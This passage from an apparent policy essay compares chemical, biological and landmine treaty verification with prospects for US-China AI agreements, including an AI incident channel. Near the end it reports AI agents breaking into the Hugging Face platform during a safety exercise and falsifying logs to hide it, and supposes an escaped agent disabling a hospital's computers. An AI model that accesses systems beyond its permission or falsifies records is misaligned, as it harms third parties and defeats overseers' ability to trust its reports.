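Six weeks later The New York Times reported on several secret American biodefence projects. In one, a Pentagon team had bought commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether anyone would notice. Apparently nobody noticed, and the factory made harmless relatives of anthrax. The project supports the American argument that inspectors would miss small plants. It also gave the United States something to hide from inspectors, since a foreign government might well have called the factory a violation.

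The convention has had to rely on confidence-building measures, chiefly annual reports on laboratories and outbreaks that many parties never send. Parties can also complain to the Security Council, but this has worked no better. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. Governments can also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate an alleged attack with biological or chemical weapons. According to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), Russia, China and 16 other states called in October 2026 for a review of the investigation rules, whose core has not changed since 1990.

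### An AI system to check for germs

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the announcement a meaningful opportunity, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was less positive, but noted that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

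Few details followed. In October the United States (2025) urged other governments to help develop tools for enforcement, verification and implementation. On 15 December it held an event for diplomats in Geneva, where the main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the arms control official who later accused China of a nuclear test. The flyer for the event, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?" CBW Events (2025) took DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level interest but found many aspects of the proposal unresolved.

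AI could plausibly help by searching scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. But if it flagged a suspicious fermentation plant, someone would still have to inspect it, and the biological weapons convention gives nobody the right to do so. The accused government might also ask who had trained the system and on whose intelligence.

A working group of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention has been trying since 2023 to agree on ways to strengthen it, including verification. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported after the August 2026 session that delegates had made progress on a body to follow scientific developments but still disagreed about controls on transferring materials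 and technology. The group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. It needed ratification by any 65 states, so no single state could block it, yet the United States, China and Russia all ratified it that year. Each party declares any chemical weapons and weapons factories it has, then destroys them while inspectors watch.

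Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share, about 40,000 tonnes, in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Both finished years late. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile as early as 1985, so inspectors were not the main reason for the destruction, but they let each country see that the other was destroying its weapons.

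The second, permanent task is to keep ordinary industry from making new weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how useful they are for making weapons and how common they are in commerce.

| Chemicals | Example | When a site must declare | Notice before a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons, with few other uses | Sarin | Almost any production; one tonne is the limit for a whole country | 24 hours |
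| Schedule 2: key ingredients, with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | One tonne a year for most ingredients | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics and once a war gas | 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

At a declared plant, inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Before the pandemic, roughly 5,000 sites were subject to inspection and inspectors made about 240 visits a year, an average of about one visit per site every 20 years. They visit the riskiest sites much more often. The aim is to deter anyone from hiding a weapons programme in a large commercial plant.

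Under managed access, the host may remove papers, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The OPCW can run its instruments in a blinded mode, where the software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. The inspectors learn whether the sample contains a nerve agent but not what else the company is making. The OPCW has thus solved a chemical version of the problem Daley sets for AI, which is how to separate evidence of compliance from everything else the inspector might learn.

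### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections reach only declared sites. For anywhere else the convention provides the challenge inspection, which several draft AI agreements copy. Any party can demand one at any place in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The steps are tightly timed:

1. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a frivolous or abusive request, for which three quarters of its 41 members must vote.
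2. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
3. Within 36 hours of landing, the team must reach the edge of the site, where it can watch and search vehicles that leave.
4. Within 108 hours of landing, the team must get inside, under managed access.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more.

A state therefore has about five days to clean up. Chemical traces often survive a cleanup of that length, but a data centre's operator could delete a model and its logs in minutes.

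No party had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, when the OPCW published its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW trains for one every year, but 51 parties had not named the airport or border crossing where a team would arrive, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies it could use. The staff cannot start an inspection themselves. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded governments that only they can act on allegations.

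Their reluctance has several likely causes. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and a team that finds nothing will seem to clear the accused. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Washington has itself weakened inspections, because the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse one that might threaten national security and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Other governments could impose the same limits on inspections in their own territory.

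The threat of a challenge inspection alone may deter cheating. But after nearly 30 years without such an inspection, a government considering cheating has little reason to expect one.

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) says that the convention was designed for willing members and has no real means of enforcement, while Syria had joined only under pressure. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed under OPCW supervision. But in 2017 the government of Bashar al-Assad carried out two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah, according to an OPCW investigation described in al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The government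 had either hidden some sarin in 2013 or made more later.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes another attack, on Douma in April 2018, which killed about 43 people. Still no government asked for a challenge inspection. The OPCW used improvised missions, which needed Syrian cooperation on the ground. Russia used its Security Council veto to end an earlier joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN. In 2021 the convention's parties suspended Syria's voting rights, over the objections of Russia and China.

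Inspectors found the missing weapons only after Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government invited them in. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May that they had found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, and thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

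Russia's case is more troubling for a US-China treaty, because Russia is a great power. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the agent, and in 2020 it found a similar one in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied involvement in both cases. In 2021, 45 countries formally questioned Russia about Navalny under the convention, but went no further. A challenge inspection would very probably have found nothing, because a few grams of nerve agent could be anywhere in Russia.

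The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accuses Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" in the war in Ukraine. In samples from the front, OPCW laboratories have found CS, a riot-control gas that the convention forbids in warfare. According to TASS, Russia's mission to the OPCW called the reports baseless and said OPCW staff had no authority to investigate. The other parties have voted Russia off the Executive Council, which is embarrassing for Moscow but has not changed its conduct.

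The inspectors have done well with stockpiles of thousands of tonnes and badly with small amounts that a government wanted to hide, so it matters how much a violator needs. A few grams are enough to kill a dissident but not to win a war. Enforcing a ban on AI training runs that need tens of thousands of chips would be more like searching for stockpiles. It would become more like searching for Novichok if developers learned to train equally dangerous models on far fewer chips.

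### Why chemistry got inspectors

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, uses two variables to explain which technologies states manage to control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, whether they follow different paths of development, where states deploy them and how fast one can become the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a closer look exposes more secrets when integration is high. That exposure worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Vaynman described in earlier work with Coe.

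Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" without workable agreements where both problems are severe. They tested their theory on 29 episodes involving 24 technologies and judged that 23 of the episodes strongly supported it. Their placements for three technologies and their forecast for AI follow.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration (military / civilian) | Zone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
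| Long-range rockets since 1970 | High | Low / low | Best prospects | Treaties with various checks |
| Chemical | Low | Low / high | Hard to detect, but manageable | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological since 1953 | Low | Low / high | Dead zone | Treaty without verification |
| AI | Probably low | Probably high / high | Dead zone | No treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological weapons identical scores on their two variables but place them in different zones. The variables therefore cannot explain why one convention got inspectors and the other did not, and the known outcomes seem to have influenced the placement. Vaynman and Volpe rate the biological case as only moderate support for their theory. They also note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets, which suggests that a suspicious industry can still help write rules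 it will accept.

Other differences could explain the contrast. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas, while a flask of bacteria can grow into an arsenal in days. Governments agreed on the biological ban in the middle of the Cold War and on the chemical one just after it ended, when inspections were already routine for missiles. The United States wanted a chemical inspectorate in 1993 and opposed a biological one in 2001, under a different president. Inspectors might have caught Biopreparat, but comparing two treaties cannot establish that they would have, or that AI inspectors would perform as well as the OPCW's.

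Daley puts the computing clusters that train advanced AI between missiles and biology. Outsiders can find a large cluster, as they can a missile base, but its purpose is harder to determine than a vaccine plant's because the operator can change it by loading different software. Armies have also already integrated AI more than they did germs, which they kept in a few specialised units.

However, a technology can become easier to verify. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the plan failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the first missile limits followed. The United States and China might deliberately do something similar by confining large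 training runs to sites that do no intelligence or military work. Inspectors would then be less likely to learn secrets there, but the arrangement would not reveal a hidden site elsewhere.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should limit what others do with AI rather than what they possess, because the effects of actions are easier to observe. They concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That delay may be tolerable for a rule on cyberattacks or deployed weapons, but limits on use are a poor substitute for a cap meant to keep a dangerous system from existing.

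## The landmine and cluster bomb bans: treaties made without the great powers

The great powers all belong to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The treaty bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near, but allows mines built to stop vehicles. It has no standing inspectorate. It is probably the most encouraging precedent for anyone who wants willing states to start an AI treaty on their own, though less so since 2022.

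### Leaving the consensus forum

By the early 1990s, mines left over from wars in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year. Six aid and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first took up the problem in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a change. In May 1996 they agreed only on restrictions, such as requiring mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves after a time.

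That October Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for governments that favoured a ban. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997. Only states that had endorsed a total ban in advance could participate fully, and a two-thirds majority could outvote the rest.

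The United States joined these talks late and with conditions. It wanted an exception for Korea, permission to keep the antipersonnel mines it packaged with antitank mines, and a broader right to withdraw. One option on its list would have given each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council a veto over entry into force. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign the treaty, but 122 states signed it in December. The treaty needed 40 ratifications, which could come from any states, and it entered into force in March 1999.

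Canada and its allies prioritized a strong treaty over universal membership. A weaker treaty would have made the mines it permitted seem acceptable, while a total ban would bind willing states at once and make violations easy to recognise. They hoped that armies outside the treaty would then find mines embarrassing to use and hard to buy. The obvious objection was that the ban would disarm the countries that mattered least. Of the treaty's 166 parties in late 2025, 67 had never owned antipersonnel mines, except in some cases for training, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*.

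### What changed, inside and outside

The other parties had more to give up, and 94 of them have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. The campaign's records also allow a worldwide comparison over time.

| Measure | In the early years | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| Mines held by countries outside the treaty | About 160 million (1999) | Perhaps under 50 million (2025) |
| Countries that make mines or keep the option | More than 50 had made them at some point | 12 (2025), 15 (2026) |
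| Recorded casualties | More than 9,000 (1999) | About 3,500 (2013), 6,929 (2025) |
| UN vote in support of the treaty | 142 for, none against, 18 abstaining (1997) | 173 for, 1 against, 14 abstaining (2024) |

Nearly all of the drop in the first row comes from China. The campaign once estimated that China had 110 million mines. In 2014 China told the campaign that it had fewer than five million, and nobody outside China has checked. Much of the drop may therefore reflect a correction to the campaign's estimate rather than the effect of stigma.

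Exports give better evidence that the treaty influenced countries outside it. At least nine of them, including China, Russia, India and the United States, formally suspended their exports. From 1999 until late 2024, the campaign did not conclusively document any state selling or giving antipersonnel mines to another. The treaty does not explain every suspension, since the United States suspended its exports in 1992, before the treaty existed. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States also stopped producing the mines without joining.

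Casualty figures are harder to interpret, because they include victims of antivehicle mines and unexploded shells and depend on how well each country reports. The ban contributed to the long decline after 1999, but so did the end of several wars and funding for clearance, much of it American. The recent rise comes largely from countries outside the treaty. Two of them, Myanmar and Syria, had half of the 2025 casualties reported in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). In Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, casualties rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*.

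Outsiders mostly changed their behaviour where it cost them little. Those with a war to fight went on using mines when they wanted to.

Checking is weak even among the parties. They submit annual reports, and the campaign, which supports the ban, collects public evidence on whether they comply, but it says this is not a formal inspection regime. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party, of laying new mines along their border. A Thai soldier lost a leg to a mine on 23 July, and four days of fighting followed. Cambodia said that the mines were old and that nobody independent had investigated. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. The treaty lets its members vote to send a fact-finding mission, but Thailand first asked for clarification through the UN Secretary-General and did not receive an answer until October.

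### American policy

The United States has moved towards and away from the landmine treaty several times. Before the latest American landmine policy appeared, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had counted seven since 1996.

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Aims to join by 2006 if the army finds alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops that aim, but promises to give up mines that do not destroy themselves |
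| 2014 | Obama | Ends production and limits use to Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows production, and use anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limits and the aim of joining |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Removes the limits again |

The Pentagon's memo of 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025) describes landmines as a "force multiplier". It lets senior commanders authorise them in any region and orders the armed forces to stop destroying usable stocks. It also keeps Bush's 2004 promise that any mine the United States lays will destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it.

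For about three decades American forces acted almost as though the United States had joined the mine ban treaty. They last laid antipersonnel mines in 1991, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. But they had little need of mines, because they fought mostly with control of the air and against enemies unlikely to overrun them. In March 2026 American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran, according to a passage from the campaign's latest report in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, but their use would fit with the government no longer treating mines as shameful.

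### Cluster munitions

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and remain dangerous, like mines. Talks that required consensus stalled in 2006, so Norway gathered the states willing to agree to a ban, and they adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. About 110 states belong to it. The United States, Russia, China and India again stayed out, as did Ukraine. Members have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions.

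For a while the United States seemed to be moving toward the ban on cluster munitions. In 2008 it promised to stop using the less reliable types within ten years, but the Trump administration abandoned that policy in December 2017, as Army Technology reports. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the ban.

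### Russia's neighbours leave

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, some made as recently as 2021. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributes the resulting contamination to the most widespread mine use in decades.

Five parties that border Russia then withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, the first states to do so. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). If Poland gets them all, its stockpile will be the second largest known, after Russia's 26.5 million, and will equal more than a quarter of all the mines the treaty's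 members have destroyed.

Some of these countries' generals had advised against leaving the landmine ban. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that the army had far more efficient weapons. Estonia's commander told parliament that December that the country could be defended without withdrawing. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended withdrawal, to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Russia had already been laying mines on a large scale for three years, so its mines alone do not explain the timing. Doubts about American protection, which grew sharply in early 2025, may have mattered more.

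In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, because a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war is over. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The campaign replies that the treaty has no provision for suspension and bans mines "under any circumstances", including war. Ukraine has since made and used mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones. Military analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025) thought the mines could help slow the Russian advance. The wartime rule did not stop Ukraine from using mines, and it may have encouraged neighbouring states to withdraw while they were still at peace.

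These cases come close to showing that a partial ban fails for members threatened by an outsider. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when Russia looked less dangerous, and South Korea never joined. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in and criticised the withdrawals, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. The treaty still has 162 parties, and 157 of them report having no stockpile. The damage is regional so far, although the reaction elsewhere has been mild. The campaign could name only 22 parties that expressed deep concern at the withdrawals.

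Better inspections would not have kept the five states in the treaty. In the earlier arithmetic on cheating, a low chance of detection deters a state when the forbidden weapon adds little. If undetected cheating is worth 6.5, compliance 6 and detected cheating 2, a detection rate of 11% is enough. But if fear of invasion pushes the value of compliance below 2, even certain detection will not deter the state, and it may as well break the rule openly.

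### What other treaties suggest

The mine ban has no sanctions, and its critics can cite *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The researchers searched 24,096 records from 11 databases, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between three or more countries, and pooled the 82 better ones. They converted the results to a common statistical scale so that they could compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour.

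Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that future treaties of this kind are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

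That seems too strong. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, in which case the sanctions aren't the reason those treaties work. The pooled studies also mix security with human rights and the environment, where oversight often means a committee reading reports. They leave out two-country agreements, including the missile treaties whose inspectors counted warheads. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether inspections would help a US-China deal, though it is a better warning about large AI treaties that would rely on reporting alone.

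One finding supports the Canadian strategy. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger ones than studies that started at ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and his colleagues take this as a sign that treaties work more by changing what governments consider acceptable than by creating legal obligations. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to do better, perhaps because negotiators in large ones weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

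### Which uses of AI resemble mines

Canada could give up antipersonnel mines without much fear that Russia's would defeat it, because mines rarely decide a war. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross looked at 26 conflicts and found little evidence that mines had decided them. A country that cleared its minefields also made its own farmers safer, whatever its rivals did. Many of the countries that gave up mines could rely on better weapons or on an American alliance.

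A cap on AI training has none of these advantages, since a single state outside it could gain a decisive lead or cause a catastrophe.

Weapons that select and attack people without a human decision are a closer parallel to landmines. A mine is a crude example of such a weapon, since nobody chooses whom it kills. Autonomous weapons may become cheap, and their victims would include civilians whose injuries campaigners could document. But armies expect much more from autonomous drones than they ever did from mines, so giving them up while rivals keep them would be riskier. Violations would also be harder to prove, because the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or a program picked the target, whereas a buried antipersonnel mine is itself evidence.

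Governments would also ask for exceptions. In 2015 the Russian designers of the POM-3 mine claimed that its sensor could distinguish soldiers from civilians by their footsteps, and the Pentagon defends its self-destructing mines as safer for civilians. Makers of autonomous weapons can similarly argue that better software makes the weapons more humane. The Mine Ban Treaty avoided that argument by making no exception for smarter mines, which is one reason the United States stayed out.

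Bans on AI tools that produce sexual images of children, or that score citizens on their behaviour, fit the pattern better. A country that adopts such a ban protects its own people and loses little if China or the United States does not, so other states could begin without them. Mass surveillance is harder to ban because a government that depends on it to stay in power will not give it up, even if every other country does.

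## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

No treaty on AI binds both the United States and China. Their governments have discussed AI on and off since November 2023. They have produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and an understanding about military decisions that is known mainly from an American official's description. None of these limits what either country may build or lets anyone check what it builds.

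### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their governments reported the result differently (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). According to the American text, the two leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese text was vaguer and listed AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects for cooperation.

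The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American team, led by the White House and the State Department, wanted to manage specific risks. China seemed to see the dialogue more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

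Biden and Xi met again in Peru that November and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how some accounts describe it. Either country could still let AI interpret radar warnings or recommend a response, and leave a president a few minutes to approve it. Probably neither government ever meant to let a machine decide on its own, so both gave up little by making the promise. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

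### The Beijing summit, May 2026

In the spring of 2026, officials and industry saw Mythos, a model from Anthropic, as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and hospitals. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

The two governments again gave different accounts of the visit. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, but it gave no date, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).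 Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. The US trade representative said that chip controls had not come up.

### The September dialogue

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, held the first round of AI talks in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. On the day of the leaders' meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". The White House published the outcome late the following night in a fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's version. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*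 (2026) quotes the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting.

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders agreed to use | "AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | The same |
| Human control | No mention | AI "must be kept under human control" |
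| Misuse | No mention | The two can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |

The first row is minor but awkward for the White House, which announced an agreement on a word the Chinese government then did not use. The last two rows matter more because they show that Xi wanted general principles on the record, while Trump's officials wrote down only the mechanisms.

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

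### Shenzhen: an understanding without a text

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

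VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The leaders could put a promise in writing when they wanted to, as they did the same day in their declaration with Putin on nuclear war.

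Bessent's two phrases mean different things. A commitment covering "any military decisions" would apply to a single drone choosing a single target, while one covering "major military actions" might be met if a general approved an offensive and a thousand drones then picked their own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Seven weeks before the summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and nothing in the understanding, as Bessent described it, clearly prevents that expansion.

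Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless someone defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, leaving humans involved in name only.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November and was being prepared through the trade talks.

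### What the incident channel needs

The most concrete of these agreements is the channel for AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that neither side had made clear what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other.

If an AI agent being tested in California escaped and shut down a hospital's computers in Shanghai, Washington would have to know about it before it could warn Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, still listed incident reporting among the matters for Congress to legislate. China has more rules, but many of the duties they impose apply to companies that offer AI services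 to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. Those duties might not cover a laboratory accident involving a model that no customer has used.

The governments must then agree on which incidents require a warning. Triolo thinks that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Kyle Chan of Brookings, another think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. If they wait for such harm, the warning might come after the damage. Triolo's trigger could bring a warning before the hospital's computers fail, but it would also produce many more warnings, most of them about minor incidents.

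A hotline also needs competent people to answer it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Experience with military hotlines is discouraging. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, argues that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That could be too slow for an exchange between automated cyber defences, which could escalate in minutes.

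A useful warning could reveal which security hole the agent used or how capable an unreleased model is, and a rival could exploit either. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well the two sides protect such information. The receiving government also has to believe the warning. An attacker could pass off a deliberate operation as an accident, and the channel gives the victim no right to examine the logs.

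### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They do not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no enforcement or verification.

The agreements are still useful. If the hospital in Shanghai loses power during a crisis over Taiwan, a credible call from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the outage as the start of a war. But Beijing would not learn from such a call whether an American laboratory was secretly training a forbidden model, so the chance of detecting a violation of a training cap would stay about where it is now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view,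 China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Such measures also break down easily. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 the two governments promised not to hack commercial secrets for their own companies' benefit. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on what a hacker intended and neither side trusted the other to judge. "Human involvement" in a military decision could be just as hard to judge.

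### What each side suspects

Sullivan says the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, similarly warned before the September talks that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Xi said in July that AI must stay under human control, but in the same speech opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators told readers Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing.

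The suspicion extends to equipment that might verify a treaty. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls in Congress for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator saw location tracking, which an American negotiator might offer as reassurance, as a possible means of spying.

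American officials' three main charges are theft, smuggling and bad faith. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models from their outputs, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most powerful AI as it says. The Los Angeles Times also raises the worry that Beijing will plead weakness to win concessions, as some in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

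Neither government suspended its competitive measures for the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Chinese fears of containment have some basis. In his essay on pacing, Amodei also calls for blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation, and Zhao expects Beijing to weigh any such proposal for its effect on competition as well as safety. American doubts have some basis too, since the 2015 promise failed.

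### Neither wants to slow down

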